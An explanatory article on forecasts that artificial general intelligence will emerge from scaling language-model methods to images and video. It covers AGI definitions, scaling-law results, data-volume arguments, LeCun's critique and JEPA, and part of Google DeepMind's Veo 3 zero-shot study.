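# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence: from language models to images, video and general computer work

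## What the forecast claims and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Many forecasters expect it to grow out of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A common argument is that training very large networks on text produced broader abilities than almost anyone had predicted. Developers are now training networks on images and video in much the same way, so forecasters who make this argument expect the abilities to broaden again, until AI can do most of what people do with a computer and a telephone.

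The forecast contains three separate claims:

1. The method that worked on text also works on images and video.
2. Learning from video adds abilities that general intelligence needs.
3. The resulting systems will do most computer and communication work by some stated date.

People who agree on one of these claims often disagree on the next. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by vision researchers (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind states claim 1 plainly. His recipe is a large generative model trained on web-scale data, and he thinks it applies directly to video. In the same paper, Yuki Asano wants general intelligence to start from vision and add language later, but he doubts that a bigger video model trained with today's methods would achieve this. He holds something close to claim 2 while rejecting claim 1.

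Claim 3 can also be argued with very little support from the other two. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours extrapolates to a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. The argument hardly relies on video, and mentions more image and video data as one of several ways to improve current systems' weak perception.

Claim 2 is ambiguous, because "needs" might mean "cannot do without" or only "would benefit from". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for the stronger meaning in 2022. He gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He said that no text explains this, so no model trained on text will ever learn it. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. LeCun's example was wrong, but the claim could still be true,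 since describing what happens to the object is a different skill from noticing that something in a video is physically wrong.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together turn an input into an output. In a language model the input is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers show the network a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjust the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they push down is a sum over every position t in the text:

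−log p(token t | all the tokens before t)

A probability of 0.5 for the true next token adds about 0.7 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The task is called next-token prediction, and the long first phase of training is called pretraining.

Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes a weight for every other token available to it, then mixes in information from each in proportion to that weight. This lets an "it" late in a sentence draw on a noun near the start. The tokens don't have to be words. A transformer can also process a picture cut into small square patches, or a video cut into patches that span a few frames, once each patch is turned into a list of numbers. Much of the appeal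 of claim 1 comes from this flexibility.

Most image and video generators, however, are trained by diffusion. Developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and train the network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the network's estimate at each of many steps, usually guided by a written caption. For video, the network removes noise from many frames together to keep them consistent. Image and video generators therefore use "the same method" as language models only in a loose sense. They also rely on large scale and web data, and often on a transformer, but they often don't learn by predicting the next token.

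After pretraining, a language model only continues text, and the continuation is often useless. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. At first people did the scoring, but since 2024 developers have relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training reinforces the chains that end in the right answer. Claim 3 depends a great deal on whether this works nearly as well for tasks without checkable answers, which make up a good part of office work.

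An agent is a model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model picks an action, the software feeds back the result, and the model picks the next action. Errors compound over these steps. In 80,000 Hours' example of finding and booking a hotel, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step has about a 10% chance of getting through 20 steps, while one that is 99% reliable has about an 80% chance.

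Finally, a world model predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, takes in a user's action, such as a step to the left, and predicts what the user would then see, whereas an ordinary video generator just produces a plausible continuation. A system with a good enough world model could try out actions before taking them, which is the main reason to hope that learning from video will be useful for more than making videos.

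### From GPT-3 to video generators

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, in 2020. Kataoka and colleagues were struck that simple next-token prediction, without images, sound or a body, produced a model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Much of the forecast assumes that something similarly surprising will happen in another medium.

In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which generated images from captions. It used a transformer to predict image tokens one after another, almost the same method that language models use for text. Diffusion models soon replaced this approach, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, both from 2022. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a ranking that already put both at expert level within their narrow task. Text-to-video systems reached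 wide public notice in 2024, when OpenAI showed Sora, and Google's Veo 3 followed in 2025. 80,000 Hours illustrates the pace of progress with an otter on a plane using wifi, a subject it tried in the image generator Midjourney in 2022. By 2025 a researcher got a video of otters on planes from his first prompt.

Language models meanwhile developed separately. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, agents worked "a bit" in early 2025 and "a lot" in 2026. Chatbots also became able to take in images and sound, but the advances behind the recent optimism about how soon AGI will arrive came mostly from reasoning, code and longer chains of action. Video generators played little part in those advances, which is a reason not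 to treat claim 2 as obvious.

### What counts as AGI

A forecast date for AGI means little until the forecaster defines the term. The best-known definition is in OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's site in August 2026. The company now puts less emphasis on AGI, however. Business Insider counted 12 mentions of it in the 2018 charter and two in the operating principles of April 2026, as reported in Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years*.

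The definition in OpenAI's charter does not mention seeing or hearing, so a system would need them only as far as most valuable work does. It is unclear whether the system would also need hands, since plenty of valuable work is manual. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, concede that the wording might imply robots, but they infer that OpenAI did not intend this because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, because a company can close a division for many reasons and the charter does not exclude manual work.

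Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a scale of their own. They compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so that a test of written English counts only people fluent in it. The rungs above "No AI" are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
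- Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a defined set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. To qualify for the general version, a system must reach the level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, but it may fall short on some. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays and simple code competently but performed below that standard on most other tasks.

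On this scale, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Morris and colleagues allow that claim 2 could still be true, because a system might have to act in the physical world to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. In that case, a body would be part of one path to AGI, though the definition still would not require one.

They match OpenAI's threshold to the Exceptional level of their scale and most other well-known definitions to the Competent level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, uses "AGI" for the Competent level. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still predict different years, because one means AI that matches the median skilled adult and the other means AI that matches someone near the top of the field. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scale's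 treatment of generality as a choice between narrow and general, and propose five degrees instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which sorts human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

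| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A full score of 100 requires sight and hearing. Visual and auditory processing account for 20 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering sounds, images, video and combinations of them. A system that handled only text could therefore score at most 72. These 28 perceptual points include 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 and 16 of the 43 that it still lacked. The true perceptual share is probably larger, since several of the speed tests also involve looking or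 listening.

Reasoning scores also drop when puzzles are given as images. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-based reasoning test, when they got a written description of the puzzle instead of the image. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, takes this as a sign that the models could already do most of the reasoning but had trouble perceiving the images.

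The test's video tasks include captioning a clip, judging whether a short video is physically plausible, generating short videos, and answering questions about a whole film. Part of claim 2 is therefore true by construction under this definition, because an AI that could do every office job but couldn't follow a film would score below 100%. The score is thus a poor guide to whether video helps with anything else.

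The score also doesn't measure employability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection, that an average hides weak abilities. It covers some later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but uses a different set of 17 benchmarks, so its figures don't continue the series from 27 to 57.

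The series had not been extended by August 2026, when the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, models by then well behind the frontier. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would score higher, especially on memory, but he didn't measure it and doubted that it would reach 100% throughout. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a later note that newer models had made him more confident of this.

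Google DeepMind has since produced its own ten-part scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The scheme includes perception, and its "generation" category covers speech, text, computer control and motor movements, so physical abilities are partly included again. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, which is a lower bar than skilled practitioners of each task. This is another reason to check how a forecast defines AGI when reading its date.

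### Screen work and manual work

Claim 3 concerns work that people do by screen, keyboard and voice, such as bookkeeping, programming, customer support, legal drafting and most of management. It leaves out cooking, nursing care, building and repair. Todd similarly distinguishes AI that can do most economically important remote work from AI that can do most economically important tasks, including robotic manipulation. The second is much harder to achieve, and a date for it can't be inferred directly from a date for the first.

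Screen work includes some seeing and hearing. An agent can read a web page's code or a phone call's transcript, but charts, page layouts and video meetings lose information when converted to text. It is unclear how much they lose, and whether learning from video is the most efficient way to recover it. Many jobs also combine screen work with physical work. If an AI did all of a surveyor's paperwork, somebody would still need to walk the site.

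### How the claims combine

The numbers that follow are invented. They show how the claims fit together and are not estimates.

Suppose a forecaster gives claim 1 a probability of 0.9, claim 2 a probability of 0.6 if claim 1 holds, and claim 3 a probability of 0.5 if the first two hold. All three must hold for the forecast to come true, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, even though each step has a probability of at least 0.5.

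But 0.27 is only the chance of success through video. Suppose there is also a text-only route, in which developers train on text and code, convert screens and speech into text, and skip video. If this route has a 0.4 chance of succeeding by the same date, and we assume for now that the two routes are independent, then both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.438, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.56.

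So a good argument against the video route does surprisingly little damage to the date. Cut claim 1 from 0.9 to 0.3 and the video route falls from 0.27 to 0.09, while the overall figure slips only from 0.56 to 0.45. (All of this assumes a definition based on work. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition a text-only system cannot qualify, and the second route disappears.)

The assumption that the two routes are independent is wrong, though, because both rely on the same investors and chips, and largely on the same companies. 80,000 Hours lists an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan and a regulatory crackdown among the events that could delay larger training runs by several years. Any of these would set back both routes at once. A failure to give models lasting memory, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, would very likely do the same.

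Shared causes can lower the chance that at least one route succeeds. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The text-only route has a 0.7 chance of success in favourable conditions and 0.1 in unfavourable ones, while the video route has 0.5 and 0.04. Their average chances are still 0.4 and 0.27, as before. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.85 in favourable conditions and about 0.14 in unfavourable ones, which averages to 0.49, compared with 0.56 if the routes were independent. The video route adds less because it tends to succeed in the same conditions as the text-only route. If it succeeded only when the text-only route did, it would add nothing, and the overall chance would be 0.40.

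Dependence can also raise the combined chance that at least one route succeeds. If progress on text stalled, developers might move their money into video, making video more likely to succeed. The combined chance is highest if the two routes never succeed together, at 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67.

The strict reading of claim 2 logically implies that ceiling. If general intelligence requires what video teaches, a text-only system fails whenever claim 2 is true, so the two routes exclude each other. This makes the forecaster's numbers hard to defend. Claims 1 and 2 are both true with probability 0.54, so the text-only route's 0.4 must fall within the remaining 0.46, which means the route succeeds in about 87% of those cases. Hardly anyone who picked 0.4 would have meant that. The example makes more sense on the weaker reading, where video supplies abilities that developers might also find some other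 way.

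## Theoretical arguments that a method for text will extend to images and video

Much of the theoretical support for claim 1 comes from the observation that a language model's prediction error falls very smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. If error on images and video falls in the same way, developers have some reason to expect that using more computation will keep improving models there too.

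### The scaling law

Researchers describe the regularity with a fitted formula, called a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

- L(C) is the loss, meaning the average of −log p per token on data the model has not seen. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.
- C is the computation used in training, here in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.
- L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor towards which the curve flattens. It stands for whatever in the data no model could predict, such as the result of a coin toss.
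- C₀ is a fitted constant that sets how high the curve starts.
- α sets how steeply it falls. Ten times the computation multiplies the second term, the reducible loss, by 10^−α.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted this formula to several kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They split images and video into tokens and trained transformers to predict the next token, which is almost the same method used for language and doesn't involve diffusion. For text, they used the results from GPT-3.

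| Data | L∞ (nats per token) | α | Fall in reducible loss from 10× computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | not found | 0.048 | 10% (of the whole loss) |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video, 16 frames of 64×64 pixels | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |

The text and video exponents aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that video is easier to learn than text. The text exponent describes the whole loss because nobody could tell where the text curve flattens, while the other exponents describe only the part of the loss above the level where their curves flatten.

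For video, the fitted C₀ is 0.000022 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day of training therefore gives a loss of 0.95 + 0.22 = 1.17, and a hundred petaflop-days give 0.95 + 0.12 = 1.07. The loss keeps falling as compute grows, but this hundredfold increase lowers it by only 0.10.

One formula fits all these kinds of data, which is evidence for claim 1. The pictures were tiny, though, and the video data came to only about 100 hours. The exponent for images also shrinks as the picture grows. Henighan and colleagues estimated the computation needed to bring the reducible loss down to 1 nat per image, which would be a nearly perfect model of such images. Their estimates were about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8×8 pixels, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at 16×16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32×32. The last figure is infeasible. They point out that practical tasks don't need a perfect model, but the argument that the method will extend then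 depends on models learning what is useful long before the curve flattens.

### Training on several modalities at once

Newer studies mix text and images in one model. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters on plain text, captioned images and web pages that contain both. Averaged over the three, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute. This exponent is close to GPT-3's −0.048. For captions alone, the exponent was −0.061.

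This is weaker support for claim 1 than it looks, because the models took images as input but predicted only text. The result shows that the scaling law still holds when images are added to the input. It provides little evidence about learning to predict images, and the study included no video.

A related question is whether vision needs more data than language. Training costs about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The best D grows roughly as C^b. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for ten times as much data. Estimates of b disagree:

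| Study | b for text | b for images | What the model predicts for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.48 | Text of captions |
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.63 | Image features, by diffusion |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Image features, by diffusion |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | Image tokens and text of captions |

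(In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a small part of the network.)

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, conclude that vision needs much more data than language, and the gap between 0.53 and 0.63 does have a large effect at scale. They calculate that an ordinary network needs a ratio of image data to text data that is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found no such gap in 268 training runs.

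The results most likely differ because the studies measured different things. Diffusion error on image features and next-token error on image codes need not scale the same way, so vision may be data-hungry only under one way of training. All the image figures also come from still pictures. Tong and colleagues trained on video elsewhere in their study but measured these exponents on images, and Khandelwal and colleagues leave long video to future work.

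*Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that models trained on several modalities don't improve with more data as consistently as text models do. It reports that three successive Qwen vision models were trained on 1.4 trillion, 4.1 trillion and then 2.2 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence, since a developer may use fewer tokens because the newer ones are better. The paper's thesis is that the knowledge contained in the data matters more than the variety of tasks.

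### Why lower error does not guarantee an ability

A model with no reducible loss would predict as well as possible, so it would have every ability that helps with prediction. Real video models are far from that point. The scaling law predicts their average error, but not which abilities a model with that error will have.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one video token in 10,000 depends on knowing that a solid object can't pass through a wall. If learning this cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1, its average loss drops by 0.0002 nats. A slight improvement in predicting grass and brickwork might lower the average by 0.02 nats, a hundred times as much. The loss could therefore fall for a long time before the model learned that solid objects can't pass through walls, and the drop when it did would be too small to notice on the loss curve.

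The same arithmetic also gives reason for optimism. Henighan and colleagues further trained their 32×32 image generators to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generators' own loss had nearly flattened, so the last small reductions in loss reflected a good deal of useful knowledge.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that lower error on captions did not reliably raise scores on visual tests. They trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on a fixed budget of text and captioned images, varying only when the images were introduced. Introducing them later lowered the caption error, which fell in the larger model from 0.97 to 0.90 under the latest schedule that still kept some text alongside the images. Scores on two tests of answering questions about pictures hardly changed (0.706 to 0.709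 and 0.413 to 0.416). Scores on a third test, on reading documents, improved in the larger model but showed no consistent trend in the smaller one. Scores on text benchmarks did follow the text error closely.

Liew and colleagues suggest that questions about pictures require both vision and language, so improving one while worsening the other may not help. Scores did rise when a bigger model lowered the error on both. The models were small, and the finding doesn't show that error on images is meaningless. But predicting a video model's abilities by extrapolating its loss curve assumes a link between loss and ability that researchers have established much better for text.

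### How much data a video contains

An 8-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. At 1280 × 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the clip contains

192 × 1280 × 720 × 3 ≈ 531 million colour values.

Developers would compress these colour values before feeding them to a transformer. Henighan and colleagues used a learned compressor that replaces each block of 4×4 pixels with the number of the closest entry in a codebook of 4,096 patterns, so one token stands for 48 colour values. With this compressor, the full-size clip would take 320 × 180 = 57,600 tokens per frame and about 11 million in total.

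Newer compressors also merge neighbouring frames. Nvidia's Cosmos family, published in 2024, includes one that turns 16×16 pixels over 8 frames into a single token, which reduces the clip to roughly 86,400 tokens. A cruder method is to discard most of the video. Tong and colleagues kept one frame a second and shrank it to 224×224 pixels. In one version of their model, each frame became 256 patches, so 8 seconds would come to 2,048 tokens.

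Training takes about the same compute per token whatever the token represents, so the compute each scheme needs can be expressed as an equivalent amount of text. The table assumes three words for every four tokens and a training budget of 15 trillion tokens.

| Scheme | Tokens for the 8-second clip | Text at the same cost | Video that fits in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 pixels, every frame | 11 million | 8.3 million words | 3,000 hours |
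| 16×16 pixels over 8 frames | 86,400 | 65,000 words | 390,000 hours |
| One small frame a second | 2,048 | 1,500 words | 16 million hours |

The first row understates the difficulty, because the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The last row needs a manageable amount of computation but loses most of the motion. A glass that falls off a table hits the floor in less than half a second. At one frame a second, it can be on the table in one frame and in pieces in the next, with no frame showing the fall that the model was supposed to learn from.

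In 2020 Henighan and colleagues measured how much a picture helped their models predict its caption. A 32×32 picture provided about 8 nats of information about the caption. Models' loss on text was then about 3.4 nats per word, so the picture gave only as much information as two or three words, though it took 3,072 tokens. Larger pictures and better models would surely do better.

### Whether video can relieve a shortage of text

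Tong and colleagues also argue for turning to video on practical grounds, because good text is running out while huge amounts of video remain unused. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 it had estimated that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The later dates partly reflect findings that well-filtered web pages are better training data than people had thought, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

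Video can relieve the shortage of text only if it teaches some of what the missing text would have taught. Tong and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of raw video. The second model predicted ordinary web text very slightly better than the first, and predicted a less familiar collection of text slightly worse. This suggests that video doesn't crowd out language. But doubling the amount of text would normally have improved predictions noticeably, so the video was almost useless as a substitute for text.

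Khandelwal and colleagues found that images did some harm. By their fitted formula, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Their study suggests that visual data can also run short. A second pass over the same images was worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third pass 23%, and a fifth 3%. Earlier work on text had found that four passes over the same data were almost as good as training on new data. Some of the difference may come from Khandelwal and colleagues' mixture-of-experts design, which seems to overfit repeated data more quickly.

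The argument from a shortage of text supports video as a source of visual skill, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that video can replace text when text runs out. Developers can also get around the shortage in other ways, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which lets a model produce its own training material.

### Whether generating video forces understanding

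Geirhos's contribution to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues explains why a model might learn more from predicting video than the loss curve alone suggests. Neural networks take shortcuts. A network trained to label photographs can learn to answer "cow" for any picture with grass in it, or "elephant" for anything grey and leathery. A generator can't rely on such shortcuts, because it has to produce the cow as well as the grass, with the right shape, lighting and shadow. Geirhos concludes that this task is hard enough to force a model to learn a lot about the world. He prefers video to still images because a still image is a special case of a video. He also points to Google's Veo 3, which handles a range of visual tasks that nobody trained it for.

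The argument is sound up to a point, and something like it turned out to be true of text. Its weak point is the word "force", because training penalises every error only in proportion to how much it adds to the loss, and a physical mistake may add very little. A video generator can get the grass, the cow and the shadow right and still occasionally show the cow walking through a fence.

The evidence is also mixed on whether generating images and understanding them are the same skill. In the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, training on text helped with understanding images but hurt image generation, which you wouldn't expect if the two were one skill. But Tong and colleagues found that the same parts of their network were often active for both, and that a single way of representing images worked well for both. They also found that captioned images were essential for answering questions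 about pictures, so raw video alone was not enough.

Asano objects to the goal. He writes in the white paper that today's models train once on data that people have collected, cut up and shuffled, and then stay fixed. He wants a system that learns from a continuous stream of visual experience, as a baby does, without labels or advance knowledge of which tasks will matter. It would detect when something is new, select which parts of itself to change, and keep what remains useful. He expects the system to need several interacting parts, including a memory that works on different timescales and a model of space and motion that separates the observer's own movement from changes in the world. People would then use language to query and teach the system.

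Geirhos and Asano disagree less than this suggests. In a footnote, Asano calls scaling up video generators a reasonable bet for a practical version of visual general intelligence, and in another he says he would be happy to be wrong that more than a bigger transformer is needed. They mostly disagree about whether a system that solves any visual task but never learns from its own experience counts as general. This matters for forecasts about office work only where the work requires learning on the job, as much of it does.

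### LeCun's case against text and against pixels

LeCun agrees that video is essential but thinks generators learn from it in the wrong way. His argument against text-only learning starts by comparing how much data a language model and a child receive. In a March 2024 post, he assumed that a large language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, so the child receives 20 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes over those hours. On these figures, the child has seen 50 times as much data as the model was trained on.

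The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed 1 byte a second per fibre and a training text of around 3 × 10¹³ tokens, which made the visual and text totals about equal, near 10¹⁴ bytes. A weaker version of his point still holds, because a child takes in more data through the eyes in four years than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

A more serious reply is that most of those bytes are repetition. The 8-second clip takes up 531 megabytes at one byte per colour value. Streamed at 3 megabits a second, a normal rate for that picture size, it takes 3 megabytes, about 180 times less, and looks much the same. Ordinary compression shrinks English text only about three or four times. (It would be unfair to divide LeCun's figure for the child by 180, because the retina has already compressed the signal before it reaches the optic nerve.)

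LeCun answers that this kind of learning needs redundancy, because if nothing in a frame could be predicted from the rest, there would be nothing to learn. This is correct, but it undermines his own comparison, because the number of bytes seen is a poor measure of what there is to learn. There is nothing to learn from an hour of television static, despite its enormous number of bytes, and almost nothing to learn from an hour of a blank wall, which is perfectly predictable. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University argues in the white paper that diversity drives learning and that scale is just the easiest way to get it. People blind from birth are also a problem for the strict version of claim 2, since they take in far less sensory data than sighted people and are just as intelligent, although they do have touch, hearing and a body.

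LeCun's second argument is against predicting pixels. A video can continue in a vast number of ways, and most of the differences between them don't matter. If a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or position +1, a model that minimises squared error predicts that it will end up at 0, which it never does. In a real scene, averaging the possible outcomes in this way produces a blur. A text model can avoid this by assigning a probability to each possible next token, but there is no practical way to list all possible next frames.

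His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and does the same for the hidden part. A second network predicts the hidden part's representation from the visible part's. Training compares the predicted representation with the actual one rather than comparing pixels, so the encoder can discard the flutter of leaves and keep the path of a car. But the encoder can also make prediction trivially easy by giving every video the same representation, and developers need extra techniques to prevent this collapse.

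The blur is less of a problem for modern generators than for older ones. A diffusion model generates one sharp future at random instead of averaging them all, so it would put the ball at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half. LeCun's complaint about wasted effort still applies, because the model has to generate every leaf. Ramanan bets that this won't matter and that generators will make methods such as JEPA unnecessary, partly because industry is investing so heavily in generators.

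Tong and colleagues, who include LeCun, offer evidence for a position in between. Their model generates images by running diffusion on the features of an image encoder called SigLIP 2. This worked better than diffusion on ordinary compressed pixels, both for generating images and for answering questions about them. So abstraction helped, as LeCun would predict, and the model did not have to give up generation. Raw pixels did worse at generation but came fairly close on questions. However, SigLIP 2 itself learned from images paired with text, so the result is awkward for anyone who thinks vision should come before language.

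### Abilities that more data may not supply

Critics of the forecast often say that current methods lack certain abilities altogether, and that no amount of text or video will add them.

Continual learning is the most convincing example. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects this. The usual reply is that an agent can keep notes in files and read them later. That may be enough for much office work, but it's less promising for the kind of learner Asano wants. Even at one small frame per second, 16 waking hours of video come to almost 15 million tokens, and a model would have to choose what to record before it was clear what would matter.

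On data efficiency, critics point out that people learn from a handful of examples, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated 971,000 human games of StarCraft II before it began practising against itself. Defenders reply that the comparison should start after pretraining, since language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Work on images supports this too, as Henighan and colleagues found that pretraining barely helped small models learn to classify photographs but helped large ones a great deal. David Fouhey of New York University, writing in the white paper, thinks the familiar contrast with toddlers teaches the wrong lesson, because data has solved more problems than researchers expected. But he also works with scientists who can't get more data because, for example, they can't go back to 1970 to collect animal specimens. Work that depends on a few rare cases would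 have the same difficulty.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still, while being ready to revise any of them. Preparing a company's accounts, for example, includes reconciling the bank statements, which includes finding out why one payment appears twice. Coding agents already divide jobs up and hand the pieces to other agents, so the claim that language models can't do this at all is out of date. It is less clear whether next-token prediction is a good way to learn it. In the white paper, Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University reports results on small artificial tasks that require a hidden plan before the first token of the answer. Models trained by diffusion, or to predict several tokens together, found more varied and original solutions than models trained to predict only the next token. If the result holds for larger tasks,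 language models may benefit from the way video generators are trained, whether or not they need video data.

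## Controlled tests of what video and vision models can do

If the method that worked on text also works on video, a large enough video generator should manage visual tasks that nobody trained it for, much as GPT-3 managed new language tasks. Google DeepMind tested this in September 2025 with its generator Veo 3. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) concludes that video models are on course to become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text. Geirhos, who expects the method behind language models to work on video too, is a co-author.

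### The Veo 3 study

The method is just to prompt Veo with an image, which becomes the first frame, and a written instruction. Veo generates 8 seconds of video, and the solution has to appear somewhere in it. For edge detection, the instruction is to turn every edge in a photograph into a black outline while everything else fades away. For a maze, it is to slide a red circle along the white path and stop it on a green circle.

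The team generated 18,384 videos. They used 744 of them to test 62 tasks, with 12 videos per task, and judged for themselves which ones had worked. Success varied widely between tasks. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture and showed a pair of robot hands opening a jar in all 12 videos for each task. It got a mouse through a maze to its cheese in two of 12, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one of 12.

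Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable. This is a generous standard. When the model was prompted to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, the person used a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but the tool stayed clear of the glass in only one.

The other 17,640 videos covered seven tasks that the team scored more systematically. Four of them have a clear figure to compare with:

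| Task | Veo 3, best of 10 tries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges in photographs (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90, specialised model |
| Colouring in each object separately (overlap with the true outlines, 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73, Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up one to nine animals without changing their number | 93% | 69%, guessing |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14%, Veo 2 |

The edge score probably understates Veo 3's ability, because some of the edges marked as mistakes were real ones that the human annotators had not traced, such as foliage and the profile of a tyre. The animal score overstates its ability. With nine possible counts, ten random guesses would include a correct one with probability 1 − (8/9)^10, or about 69%. The colouring test used only easy photographs with one to three large objects, and a specialised model still did better than Veo 3.

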